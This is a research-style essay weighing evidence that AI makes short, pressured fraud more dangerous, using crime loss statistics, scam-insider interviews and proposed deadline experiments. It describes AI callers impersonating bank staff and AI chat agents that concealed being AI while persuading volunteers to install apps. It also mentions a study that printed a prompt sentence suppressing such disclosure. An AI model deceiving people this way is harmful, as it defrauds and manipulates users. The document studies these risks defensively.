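The evidence that AI makes brief encounters more dangerous is strongest on how many people scammers can reach. In September 2026, KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* reported that the security company Group-IB had found a criminal service whose AI caller poses as a bank employee named Carolina. KnowBe4 sells training against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but the service's existence shows that criminals no longer need to build an AI caller themselves. The number of victims is unknown.

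Voice phishing has become more common in attacks on companies. In an incident-response report for 2025, 11 per cent of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6 per cent with email phishing, according to Tech.co's *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a “Significant Surge”*. These figures don't separate AI callers from human ones, and some of the groups involved phone company help desks, which people can do well without AI.

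Tu and colleagues used recordings to reach 3,000 phones in a week, so automation is not new. AI adds the ability to hold thousands of conversations at once and respond to what each person says.

Whether AI callers are cheaper than human ones depends on what the humans earn. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of an AI scam call at 39 cents, using prices from around early 2024. A person talking without breaks could make about 33 calls of that length in an hour, so the AI cost as much as a worker paid about $13 an hour. That is less than most American workers earn, but more than many earn in the poorer countries where, the researchers note, fraudsters run their call centres.

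Heiding and colleagues estimate that a fraudster who paid American wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, a single line calling non-stop would take 226 to 655 days to repay the $16,120 development cost. A hundred lines would take two to seven days, if there were enough people to call and the profit per line stayed the same. The estimate is based on what people said they would do, so the profits could be much larger or smaller.

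There is no comparable evidence that AI is more persuasive than a human caller. None of these experiments put both on live calls with the same targets. AI's lead in fast text came from delivering more information, which is much harder to do by voice. The closest comparison that measured compliance is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which 46 per cent of participants complied with an AI's request and 18 per cent with a human's. But that experiment had only 22 participants, and they exchanged text messages for a week before being asked for anything, which gave the AI time to win their trust.

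## Reported losses and scams that last for weeks

The telephone experiments show that a short call can get people to reveal their passwords, but they don't measure how much of the money lost to fraud is lost through such calls. Official loss records are the best available test of the claim that much serious harm comes from brief, pressured encounters. The test is rough because the agencies that publish these records classify frauds by type and don't report how long the contact lasted or how long the victim had to decide.

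### What Americans reported in 2025

People can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. The table shows seven of the report's categories, with average losses calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Category | Complaints | Losses (millions) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 | $118,500 |
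| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 | $123,000 |
| Tech or customer support | 47,794 | $2,135 | $44,700 |
| Romance and other false relationships | 23,159 | $929 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 | $24,600 |
| Phishing | 191,561 | $216 | $1,100 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 | $1,400 |

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate the email account of someone the victim does business with, and use it to divert a payment.

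Phishing accounted for 19 per cent of all complaints but only 1 per cent of losses. The loss figure understates phishing's importance because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal uses a phishing email to get into a company's mailbox and then diverts a payment, the FBI may count the whole loss as business email compromise.

Investment fraud accounted for 41 per cent of losses. Most of that share, $7.2 billion, was lost to cryptocurrency investment frauds, which the FBI describes as "long-term scams".

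### Sorting the losses by length of contact

Sorting the categories by how long the fraudster and victim are usually in contact gives an estimate of how much money people lose in brief encounters. Victims lost $3.3 billion to tech support scams, government impersonation, phishing and extortion, which are usually brief, and $9.6 billion to investment and romance fraud, which usually last longer.

Business email compromise could count as either a short scam or one that lasts for weeks. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was about to buy a property received an email that appeared to come from the company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The buyer already intended to pay, so one email with the wrong account number was enough. In other cases, criminals may read a company's email for weeks or exchange several messages with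 its accounts department. The table shows how the answer changes with the classification.

| Treatment of business email compromise | Usually brief | Usually long | Brief share of sorted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $3.3bn | $9.6bn | 25% |
| Counted as brief | $6.3bn | $9.6bn | 40% |
| Counted as long | $3.3bn | $12.6bn | 21% |

Long scams account for larger losses than brief ones in all three versions. Another $5.0 billion is unsorted, including losses from data breaches, undelivered goods and fake jobs. If all of that and all losses from business email compromise came from brief encounters, the brief total would be $11.3 billion, or 54 per cent of all losses. That assumption is extreme, since many data breaches involve no persuasion.

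Complaint counts show the opposite pattern. Excluding business email compromise, the brief categories have about 361,000 complaints and the long ones about 96,000. Extortion may not belong in the brief group, because criminals often pose as a possible partner to obtain sexual images before they make threats. Without it, complaints about brief scams still outnumber those about long ones by nearly three to one. A complaint need not involve a loss, so not all of these frauds succeeded.

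The claim therefore holds if "much" means many incidents or several billion dollars, but not if it means most of the money.

Each category also contains exceptions. The FBI counts "grandparent" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, under romance fraud, though one call may be enough. By contrast, some tech support and government impersonation scammers send couriers to collect cash or gold, which probably takes longer than one call. Courier scams produced only about 725 complaints but cost $312 million, an average of $430,000 per complaint, and few people could gather that much cash or gold during a single phone call.

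Account takeover is the closest match to the caller who poses as a bank employee. Criminals often pretend to be a bank's support staff to get into a victim's account. Victims reported losing $360 million this way in about 4,700 complaints. The FBI lists account takeover as a trend, not a crime type, so these losses are already counted under other categories.

### Losses that nobody reports

Many victims never file a complaint with the FBI. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the reported figure.

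Under-reporting changes the comparison only if it differs between brief and long scams. Let L and B be the reported losses from long and brief scams, and let r(L) and r(B) be the shares of the true losses that victims report. The true losses are then L/r(L) and B/r(B), so brief scams take more money if

r(L)/r(B) > L/B.

If business email compromise is counted as brief, L/B is about 1.5. Total losses to brief scams, including unreported ones, would then be larger than losses to long scams if, for example, victims reported 15 per cent of the money lost to long scams but only 9 per cent of the money lost to brief ones. If business email compromise is counted as long, L/B is 3.9, and the difference in reporting would have to be much larger.

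The advocacy group's estimate can't settle this because the group appears to have multiplied all the FBI's figures by the same number. Its figures for cryptocurrency losses and AI-related fraud are also both about 7.1 times the FBI's.

Reporting rates could be lower for short scams or for long ones. Someone who loses $100 to a phishing message may not think it worth reporting, but victims of long scams often don't know they are being scammed. In an FBI operation called Level Up, agents contact people who appear to be paying into fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78 per cent had not realised that it was a scam.

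### Money that the FBI recovered

A fraud can also fail after the victim has paid. In 2025 an FBI team tried to stop $1.16 billion in fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. In one case, home buyers had sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyer by email. The full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it.

Even when a transfer is instant, the victim may therefore have to stay deceived until the fraudster has moved the money out of reach. But the $679 million equals only about 3 per cent of the year's reported losses, so most fraudsters evidently had enough time to move the money.

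### Britain and Australia

British and Australian figures show a similar division of losses. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers £576.4 million that victims themselves sent to fraudsters in 2025. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) combines reports made to several Australian organisations, with losses totalling A$2.18 billion. The table sorts each country's losses, with percentages rounded.

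| Type of fraud | US | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually long: investment and romance | 46% | 45% | 45% |
| Usually brief | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Diverted business payments and similar | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Everything else | 24% | 31% | 40% |

The brief group contains impersonation scams for the UK, and phishing and remote-access scams for Australia. The figures in the first row agree closely partly by chance, because the three countries define and collect them differently.

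In the UK, the comparison between brief and long scams depends heavily on purchase scams, in which people pay for goods or services that never arrive. These made up 71 per cent of cases and cost £118.1 million. Many probably involve only a short exchange with a seller. If they are counted as brief, along with impersonation scams and diverted payments, brief scams cost £257 million, almost the same as the £261 million lost to investment and romance scams.

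The British figures also exclude cases in which a fraudster hurries someone into reading out a one-time passcode and then uses it to spend their money, because the bank treats the payment as unauthorised. UK Finance counts 3.2 million cases of criminals using stolen card details remotely, with losses of £423.5 million. It says that criminals commonly trick people into disclosing passcodes, but doesn't estimate how many of these cases began that way. If a tenth did, that would be 320,000 cases, more than all the frauds in which victims sent the money themselves.

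The number of payments gives a rough idea of how long a scam lasted. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments per case, investment scams 3.8 and purchase scams 1.5. These averages fit the way the categories are sorted here, but a fraudster can also take many payments quickly. The FBI says an account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers at the same time.

The year in which a loss is recorded can be misleading too. UK Finance records a fraud when a bank confirms it. Someone tricked into emptying her account may find out the same day, but victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so some of the £221.5 million recorded for investment scams in 2025 comes from scams that began earlier.

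In the US, reported losses from government impersonation almost doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025. In the UK, by contrast, UK Finance (2026) reported a 12 per cent fall in losses to criminals who pose as a bank, the police or another organisation and often ask for a transfer to a "safe account". The new payment holds may have contributed to the fall, but British banks were also spending more on prevention.

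### How the source of the reports changes the picture

The Australian figures vary greatly depending on who collects the reports. In reports from the public to Scamwatch, a government service, investment scams cost 36 times as much as remote-access scams, in which a criminal persuades someone to give him control of a computer or phone. In data from banks, they cost only 3 times as much.

| Source of reports | Investment scams | Remote-access scams |
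|---|---|---|
| Scamwatch | A$172.2m | A$4.8m |
| Banks | A$190.9m | A$64.3m |

Victims may call their bank about a remote-access scam because they hope to stop the payment, and then see no reason to tell anyone else. Differences in what the sources cover could also explain part of the gap. The FBI's figures, like Scamwatch's, come from complaints, so they might also understate brief scams compared with the banks' records.

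### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI began to count complaints related to AI. It received 22,364, with reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this. Tech support scams, government impersonation, phishing and extortion together made up about $40 million.

The FBI applies the AI label whenever a complaint contains a reference to AI, so these figures are not reliable evidence that AI does far more damage in long scams than in brief ones. They could include a victim who paid into a fake "AI trading" scheme even if the criminals used no AI, and they would leave out a victim who spent weeks exchanging messages with a chatbot she thought was a person.

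The second problem probably affects some kinds of fraud more than others. Victims of a fake investment video can find out that AI was involved, because the celebrity shown in it may later deny having made it, but someone who receives a fluent phishing email has no similar way to tell.

The FBI notes that losses in AI-related investment complaints are far smaller than total investment losses, and says this shows that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. The gap could equally mean that most investment scammers didn't use AI. The categories in the breakdown by crime type add up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints, although they cover about nine-tenths of the losses. There is no earlier count for comparison, so the figures can't show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

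### Weeks of trust before an urgent demand

Sorting frauds by how long scammers and victims are in contact doesn't show when victims decide to pay. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The others included team leaders, managers and money launderers.

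The researchers divide a romance-baiting scam, which uses a friendship or romance to sell a fake investment, into three stages.

1. In the "Hook", workers send large numbers of messages, such as texts that seem to have reached a wrong number. They ask those who reply about their job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious.
2. In the "Line", a worker writes to the victim every day for weeks or months, as a successful and affectionate person who gradually begins to mention investing.
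3. In the "Sinker", a senior member of staff takes over. The victim makes a small investment, sees a profit and may even withdraw some of it. The scammers then press for larger, urgent payments. If the victim tries to take the money out, they invent fees or say that the account is frozen.

Even in a scam that lasts weeks, the victim may have little time to decide at the end. The insiders said the last stage was brief compared with the weeks before it, and that managers gave it only to their most skilled staff because it was so important. UK Finance also says that investment scammers rush people by claiming that an opportunity is available for a limited time.

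This weakens the support that the sorting exercise gives to long persuasion. Nobody has measured what share of American losses to investment and romance fraud came from payments that victims made in a hurry. If it were a quarter, for illustration, that would be $2.4 billion, and the money lost under short deadlines would rise from $3.3 billion to $5.7 billion, even without business email compromise.

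Some victims also appear to have had plenty of time. FBI agents stopped one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000 in a scam, and a man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings. Selling a house usually takes weeks, during which a false deadline would normally pass and the seller could talk to other people. The woman's belief in the investment must have lasted through that time, so it depended on trust as well as pressure.

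The interviews are good evidence of how these businesses organise their work, but weaker evidence of why people pay. Only five victims took part, and the insiders may not be typical because they were recruited through aid groups, survivor networks and other contacts.

### Which stage AI has taken over

Criminals already use AI in the long, trust-building part of the scam. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies from the chat history. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages, so most of the labour that AI could replace is in building trust.

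No insider described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model, and the researchers expected people to keep control of the final demand. Both points date from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become much more capable. Still, the interviews suggest that a test limited to short, high-pressure calls would miss the part of this fraud where AI was already used daily.

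### A week of messages and one request

To test whether an AI could build enough trust to make people comply, the researchers had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Forty-six per cent complied with the AI and 18 per cent with the human, which corresponds to 10 and 4 people.

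Because everyone received both requests, only the people who agreed to one and not the other help compare the AI with the human. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split would be ten to four, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The evidence that the AI was better at getting compliance therefore ranges from fairly good to weak, depending on how many people complied with both, which can't be worked out from the two percentages.

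The comparison has other problems. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The researchers also acknowledge that the human partners, university staff with six hours of training, lacked the experience of real scammers.

Participants did report more trust in the AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They also sent it most of their messages, and some praised it as a good listener. But the trial had no group that received the request on the first day, so it can't show how much the week of conversation contributed to compliance. The request to install the app also had no deadline and put no money at risk, so the trial didn't test an urgent demand and is better evidence about the middle stage of the scam than about the end.

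### Urgency and payment in job scams

Fake job offers can also build trust before applying pressure. In one version, scammers make small, real payments for simple online tasks, then tell the victim to deposit money to unlock better-paid ones. For *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 91 people connected with an Indian university about such offers. Of these, 37 had received a suspicious job or internship offer in the previous year. The table gives the survey's results for urgency.

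| Urgency cue | Paid | Did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 7 |
| Absent | 0 | 26 |

If urgency had nothing to do with payment, the chance that all four payers would fall among the 11 people who met an urgency cue is

(11 × 10 × 9 × 8) / (37 × 36 × 35 × 34) = 0.005.

Anagha and colleagues report this p-value from Fisher's exact test. If the counts are right, it is good evidence of an association, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

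The usual measure would be the odds ratio, but calculating it here requires dividing by zero, because the odds of paying were 4/7 with an urgency cue and 0/26 without one. Statisticians call this partial separation, since nobody paid without the cue but some people who met urgency didn't pay either. It causes the same problem as complete separation, where a cue or combination of cues perfectly divides people by outcome. A standard regression model fits better the larger it makes the effect, so there is no best value, and the software stops at some large number that depends on its settings. One of the researchers' models gave an odds ratio of 273, which they rightly warn against taking literally.

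The data are too few to estimate precisely how much urgency raises the odds of paying. The odds ratio is infinite because none of the 26 people without an urgency cue paid. If one of them had, it would have been (4/7) ÷ (1/25), or about 14. An exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the original table runs from about 1.9 to infinity, so urgency might roughly double the odds or multiply them by hundreds. A bank could not use that range to decide how much effort to put into warnings about deadlines.

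The counts are also in doubt. Elsewhere, the study reports that 16 of the 37 people had paid, but the urgency table includes only four payers. If the other 12 all belonged to the group without an urgency cue, that group's payment rate would be 46 per cent, higher than the 36 per cent for people who encountered an urgency cue, and the result would be reversed. The number of people who told the researchers how much they had paid was also four, so the table may show who disclosed a sum rather than who paid.

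The survey design could also have created an association. The researchers list urgency among the questions about scams that demand an upfront fee, but not among those about task-based scams. If people asked about task-based scams never saw the urgency question, the researchers may have recorded their missing answers as "absent" in the table. People who lost money may also remember more pressure than people who ignored the offer.

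Only 3 of the 37 people reported the offer to any authority or platform, so official loss records would miss nearly all of these encounters, whether they lasted ten minutes or several weeks.

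## How a test of short, pressured encounters could be built

The job-scam survey could not isolate the effect of urgency because the scammers chose whom to hurry. An experimenter can instead choose at random whom to hurry. The test would also need a persuader who can answer questions and a way for the target to check whether the request is genuine. The bank caller sets his deadline to stop the woman from ringing her bank, so a test in which nobody can check would leave out what the deadline is meant to prevent.

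### Complying or checking

A simple model shows how the length of a test can change which approach looks more dangerous. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that people who are still undecided comply at a rate of a per minute and stop to check at a rate of b per minute, and that either one ends the attempt. With a rate of 0.10, about one undecided person in 600 complies in any given second. The chance that someone complies by time T is then

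a/(a + b) × [1 − e^(−(a + b)T)].

The first part is the share of people who would eventually comply rather than check. The second is the share who have either complied or checked by time T. Medical researchers use the same formula when two outcomes compete. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data*, for example, applies it to patients who either die in hospital or go home.

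In this example, people comply at a rate of a = 0.10 and check at a rate of b = 0.05 when the caller is calm, and both rates are 0.20 when the caller applies pressure. Pressure doubles the rate of complying but quadruples the rate of checking, which could happen if a deadline frightens some people and makes others suspicious. The table shows the share who comply.

| Time allowed | Calm caller | Pressuring caller |
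|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 35% | 43% |
| 10 minutes | 52% | 49% |
| No limit | 67% | 50% |

The ranking reverses after about eight and a half minutes, so a researcher who stopped the test at five minutes would conclude that pressure is more dangerous, while one who waited for everyone to decide would conclude that it is less dangerous.

A fraudster might still prefer pressure even if calls had no time limit. The average call would then last 1/(a + b) minutes, which is 6.7 for the calm caller and 2.5 for the pressuring caller. If each could start a new call as soon as the last one ended, the calm caller would get 6 victims an hour and the pressuring caller 12.

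The reversal depends on pressure making people check more. If the caller stops them from checking more often by keeping them on the line, pressure is more effective at every time horizon. An experiment therefore has to measure checking as well as compliance.

The rates are easy to estimate if they stay constant. If 100 people take the calm call for five minutes, about 35 comply, and the 100 spend a total of about 352 minutes undecided. Dividing 35 by 352 gives a rate of about 0.10 per minute. But rates may well change during a call, for instance if people rush to comply just before a deadline. Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard*, show that the simple estimate then depends on when people drop out of the study. They instead take the chance that the event happens by a fixed time and divide it by the average time people spend free of any event up to then, using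 methods that allow for dropouts. In their example, a trial of blood thinners in 671 cancer patients, the rates of new clots and major bleeding both fell over six months. For a fraud test, a minute-by-minute graph of compliance and checking would be more useful than any single rate.

### A human or an AI, with or without a deadline

The simplest experiment that could show whether AI makes pressure more dangerous has four groups. Participants talk with either a human or an AI, and the persuader either claims there is a deadline or does not.

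Each participant could receive £5 in an online account at the start of the study. Later, someone claiming to work for the account's support team would ask them to move the money to a "safe" account, either within ten minutes or with no deadline. Everyone would already have read instructions giving the number of a help desk that answers truthfully within a minute. The account and the help desk would keep working after the deadline passed. Participants in Google DeepMind's experiments could also risk real money, but they did so to back a choice they had just made.

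The help desk must be independent of the persuader. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, invented a government agency and contacted 644 Americans, whose average age was 86, about suspicious activity on their files. The phone number in the letters and emails led to the same invented agency. Seventeen people rang it, and 12 of them either raised no doubts or gave information. The people who rang may have been more trusting to begin with, but even a careful person can't properly check a claim by ringing a number the fraudster supplied.

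The experiment by Yu and colleagues also shows how a single compliance score can hide differences in what people did. They classed 16.4 per cent of the 644 people as "conversions", which included anyone who took part in a call without showing scepticism. About 12 per cent shared personal information, and close to 5 per cent gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The £5 experiment should record separately whether people moved the money, whether they contacted the help desk and when they did each. It should also keep people who did neither in the results, since leaving out slow deciders can make time pressure appear to have an effect that it doesn't have.

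Some participants should get a genuine request from the real support team, so that the researchers can tell good judgement from blanket distrust.

The human and AI persuaders should state the deadline in the same words, which the software could supply. Each human persuader should also handle conversations with and without a deadline, so that an unusually talented one raises the results for both.

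### Finding the human persuaders

Live conversations with people are hard to arrange. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers paired some online participants so that one could advise the other, and gave other participants an AI adviser. They called both "an advisor", so participants did not know which they had. If the software found no human partner within three minutes, it switched the participant to the AI, which happened to 66 of the 141 people in the AI group. Each human conversation also required two participants, which is one reason 401 people produced only 263 usable trials.

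Switching people in this way can bias a comparison, because those who log on at a quiet hour are more likely to end up with the AI and may differ from those who log on at busy times. It is safer to wait until a human persuader is free and only then choose at random between that persuader and the AI.

Hiring persuaders would avoid using up participants. With 475 people in each group, the persuaders would have 950 conversations. At ten minutes each, that is about 158 hours of talking, or one long working day for 20 people.

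### Why the experiment needs 1,900 people

Suppose the compliance rates turned out as follows. These figures are invented too.

| Persuader | No deadline | Deadline | Effect of the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| AI | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

The deadline raises the AI's success by 10 points more than it raises the human's. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, because the deadline's effect depends on whether the persuader is an AI or a human.

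A compliance rate p measured in n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the variance of the interaction is the sum of the variances of the four groups. With equal groups, that is

(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65)/n = 0.605/n.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent level, the effect must be about 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 + 0.84). The number of people needed in each group is therefore

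n = 2.80² × 0.605/0.10² ≈ 475,

or 1,900 in total.

Showing only that the deadline helps the AI is much easier. This needs just the two AI groups, and the effect is 15 points instead of 10:

n = 2.80² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65)/0.15² ≈ 136.

A developer with a small budget might stop there. However, a test with 136 people per group could not show that AI makes pressure more dangerous than it already was, because a deadline may help any persuader.

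Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that many medical trials set out to study an interaction without recruiting enough people to detect one. Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify, which makes them even harder to detect. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (2026) gives an example in which the interaction is half the size of the main effect and has twice its standard error, so detecting it takes 16 times as many people. In the £5 experiment, the average effect of the deadline is 10 points, which 119 people per group would be enough to detect. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 1,900 people per group.

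The groups don't have to be equal in size. Human conversations cost more, so the researchers could put 300 people in each human group and about 706 in each AI group. This would reduce the number of human conversations from 950 to 600 without changing the test's chance of success. But with fewer than 171 people in each human group, no number of AI conversations would be enough, because the uncertainty about the human rates alone would be too large.

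### Points or odds

The size of the interaction also depends on whether the researchers express it in percentage points or in odds. In the invented results, the deadline multiplies the odds of compliance by 1.6 for humans and by 2.2 for the AI. The AI still gains more, but the contrast is less striking than 5 percentage points against 15. A study with 475 people per group would have only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting the interaction in odds, and would need about 2,500 per group for an 80 per cent chance.

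*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on sample sizes, explains that an interaction smaller than both main effects may come from the measuring scale alone. The invented results have this problem. A deadline might push everyone equally hard but raise compliance more with the AI because more people were already close to giving in to it.

Percentage points are the better choice for estimating harm, since a 15-point increase means 15 extra victims per 100 calls, whatever the explanation. The odds also matter for deciding whether AI pressure works by different means. The researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results.

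### Agreeing to be deceived

Describing the experiment honestly would reveal the answer to participants. According to *May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent?*, the American and British psychological associations both reject deception unless the research is valuable enough to justify it and no honest method is feasible. The British association also asks for a plan to manage risks and relieve any harm.

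One compromise is authorised deception, which *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* recommends. Before they volunteer, participants learn that some of what the researchers tell them may be misleading, and they agree to that without knowing which part.

In the US, this agreement can also make approval easier. Federal rules exempt some "benign behavioral interventions" from full ethics review. An intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do lasting harm, according to the rules quoted in MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a document from the US Army's medical research command. One example in the rules is having people decide how to share a small sum of cash with someone else. The exemption covers deception only if people agree to it in advance.

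Under an advisory committee's guidance, published by the US health department, HHS (2017), a timed task that causes mild stress qualifies for the exemption. A fake dating app on which every student gets rejected does not, even if the students have agreed to deception, because many would feel ashamed or humiliated. The clock and the small sum in the £5 experiment seem acceptable, but people may feel humiliated when they learn that a stranger tricked them. The researchers would be wise to ask for a full review instead of relying on the exemption.

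Other studies have told participants less. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, the trial with 60 emails per person, people agreed to a study of how well they "understand themselves and others" and did not know the researchers would send them fake phishing emails. Yu and colleagues called people who had already joined a long-running health study, and an ethics board allowed them to do so without seeking new consent. However, 82 of the 644 people they called had dementia. The HHS guidance requires that participants be able to agree for themselves, so this design would not qualify for the exemption.

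A study gives more realistic results when participants do not suspect a test, and researchers can estimate how many more people they would need if they warned participants about deception. If the warning halved all four compliance rates in the £5 experiment, the interaction would shrink to 5 points, and the study would need about 1,100 people per group. Calling participants several days after they agreed to take part might restore some of the realism.

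### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing means explaining the deception to participants once it is over. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* quotes the American Psychological Association's rule that researchers should do this as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. It also argues that debriefing can't remedy the deception, because nobody can consent to deception retroactively.

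In the £5 experiment, the explanation could appear as soon as a participant moves the money, so that nobody is left worrying. Everyone would keep the £5. The researchers could tell participants that many others also moved the money and show them how the help desk would have exposed the lie. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a test in which a Dutch ministry sent its staff fake phishing emails. The researchers explained the test to everyone the next day and reassured them that entering personal details would have no consequences. Yu and colleagues had planned a discussion and a talk on fraud, but the pandemic disrupted both, and the debriefing was still under way when they published.

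Participants' right to withdraw their data can distort the results. Suppose 35 of 100 people comply, and 10 of those are so embarrassed that they withdraw. The compliance rate then appears to be 28 per cent (25 out of 90) instead of 35. If a deadline made people more embarrassed about complying, more of them might withdraw, and the deadline would look less effective than it was. Researchers can't refuse withdrawals, but they can report how many came from each group.

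A longer test could copy the careful supervision in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The researchers screened volunteers for severe distress, set up automatic alerts for worrying words, had people read the chats twice a day and set rules for stopping. They reported no harm to participants.

### Games and role-play

Some laboratories never allow deception. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* quotes the rules of one, the Decision Science Laboratory at ETH Zurich. These laboratories want to protect their reputation, because people who have been lied to may not believe the instructions in the next experiment.

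A game can satisfy this rule. The researchers truthfully tell everyone that some callers work for the help desk and others earn money by tricking people, and may lie to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has used broadly similar games with 16,000 people, who had a financial or other incentive to keep information from their partner if it was an AI. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Anna Gausen (2025) reports that AI systems were better than humans at extracting this information. Players in such a game expect to be tricked, so researchers can infer little from their compliance rates about how many people would fall for the same call at home.

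Role-play is safer still, but less informative. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a five-stage video of a phone scam in which the caller said he was investigating a fraud ring. They had limited time for each response, and some groups received warnings from an AI. This is a good way to compare warnings, since everyone faces the same scam. But a recording can't adapt to what people say, and the researchers, not the caller, set the time limit.

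Before any person talks with a model, researchers can use simulated users to check whether it refuses the task or keeps to its instructions. Gausen regards randomised trials with human participants as the gold standard for measuring how a model affects people.

### Could the existing scores do the job?

A new test may not be worth the trouble if opinion scores already rank models correctly. The four-group experiment can't show whether they do, because it uses only one AI model. A more direct check would give the same deadline task to two models whose scores on an opinion test clearly differ. If one model got 35 per cent compliance and the other 25 per cent, about 326 people per model would be enough to detect the difference.

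One pair of models would not be enough to answer the question, but several pairs would be informative. If the better arguer always did better under the deadline too, developers could keep the cheaper test. The petition study is a reason to expect some reversals, but it compared strategies more than models, and a generally capable model might do well on both tests.

### Could the results help fraudsters?

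Fraudsters can already compare scripts by trying them on thousands of people, so learning that deadlines work would not help them much. A tested prompt that makes an AI apply pressure effectively would be more useful to them. The researchers could publish the compliance rates and the design, and share the prompts only with developers and other research groups, though this would make it harder for outsiders to repeat the work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* was more open and printed the sentence that stopped its AI models from admitting they were AI, after its researchers had told the major developers about the weakness.

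### Reach and impersonation

A stronger objection is that fraud may depend less on skill than on how many people a criminal can reach and whom he can imitate. Suppose an AI holds 100 conversations for every one a human holds, and both use a deadline. With the invented rates, the AI would have about 233 times as many victims, but only a factor of 2.3 would come from its greater skill. The experiment should therefore also report the cost and length of each conversation.

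Skill still matters when targets are scarce. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in the last stage of a romance-baiting scam the scammer has to improvise and respond quickly when the victim resists. By then the gang has spent weeks on each victim, and a clumsy demand for money would waste that work. A fraudster who rings random numbers loses less when a call fails.

Impersonation is simpler to test. All four groups would use the same cover story, so the story could not explain a difference between them. To measure the effect of impersonation, researchers could add a familiar voice or a false caller ID for randomly chosen participants. But that would double the number of groups to eight, and Kahan and colleagues note that testing more interactions raises the risk of false positives.

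### The case for longer tests

Gausen argues that researchers also need to look at longer periods, because influence "accumulates with time" and can grow with repeated exposure. Her main evidence is a trial in which 3,500 people used AI systems for a month. The researchers varied how strongly each system encouraged users to treat it as a companion. Over the month, people sought more companionship from the AI but enjoyed it less. Emotional conversations immediately improved their mood, the only one of these effects a ten-minute test would have recorded, but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

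This is good evidence that some effects of AI take weeks to appear, but weaker evidence that people become easier to defraud, because the results Gausen describes concern attachment and wellbeing, not whether people comply with a costly request. The eight-week trial of covert political persuasion found little effect from long contact, although its chatbot mentioned the subject only in passing.

Gausen's argument is about contact time, while the criticism of existing tests is strongest on decision time, so both could be right. In trust-building scams, weeks of friendly messages come before an urgent demand. An experiment could make the request to some people on the first day and to others after a month, with a deadline for some people in each group. If the deadline had a larger effect after a month, that would mean trust makes people more vulnerable to pressure. A smaller effect might mean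 that people who already trust the AI don't need to be hurried.

A month-long experiment would cost far more than the short one. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the week-long WhatsApp study, researchers would have to enrol about 691 people in each month-long group to finish with 475, and more would probably drop out over a month. Those who stayed might also be the ones who liked the AI most, so the researchers should send the request to everyone who enrolled, including people who had stopped replying.

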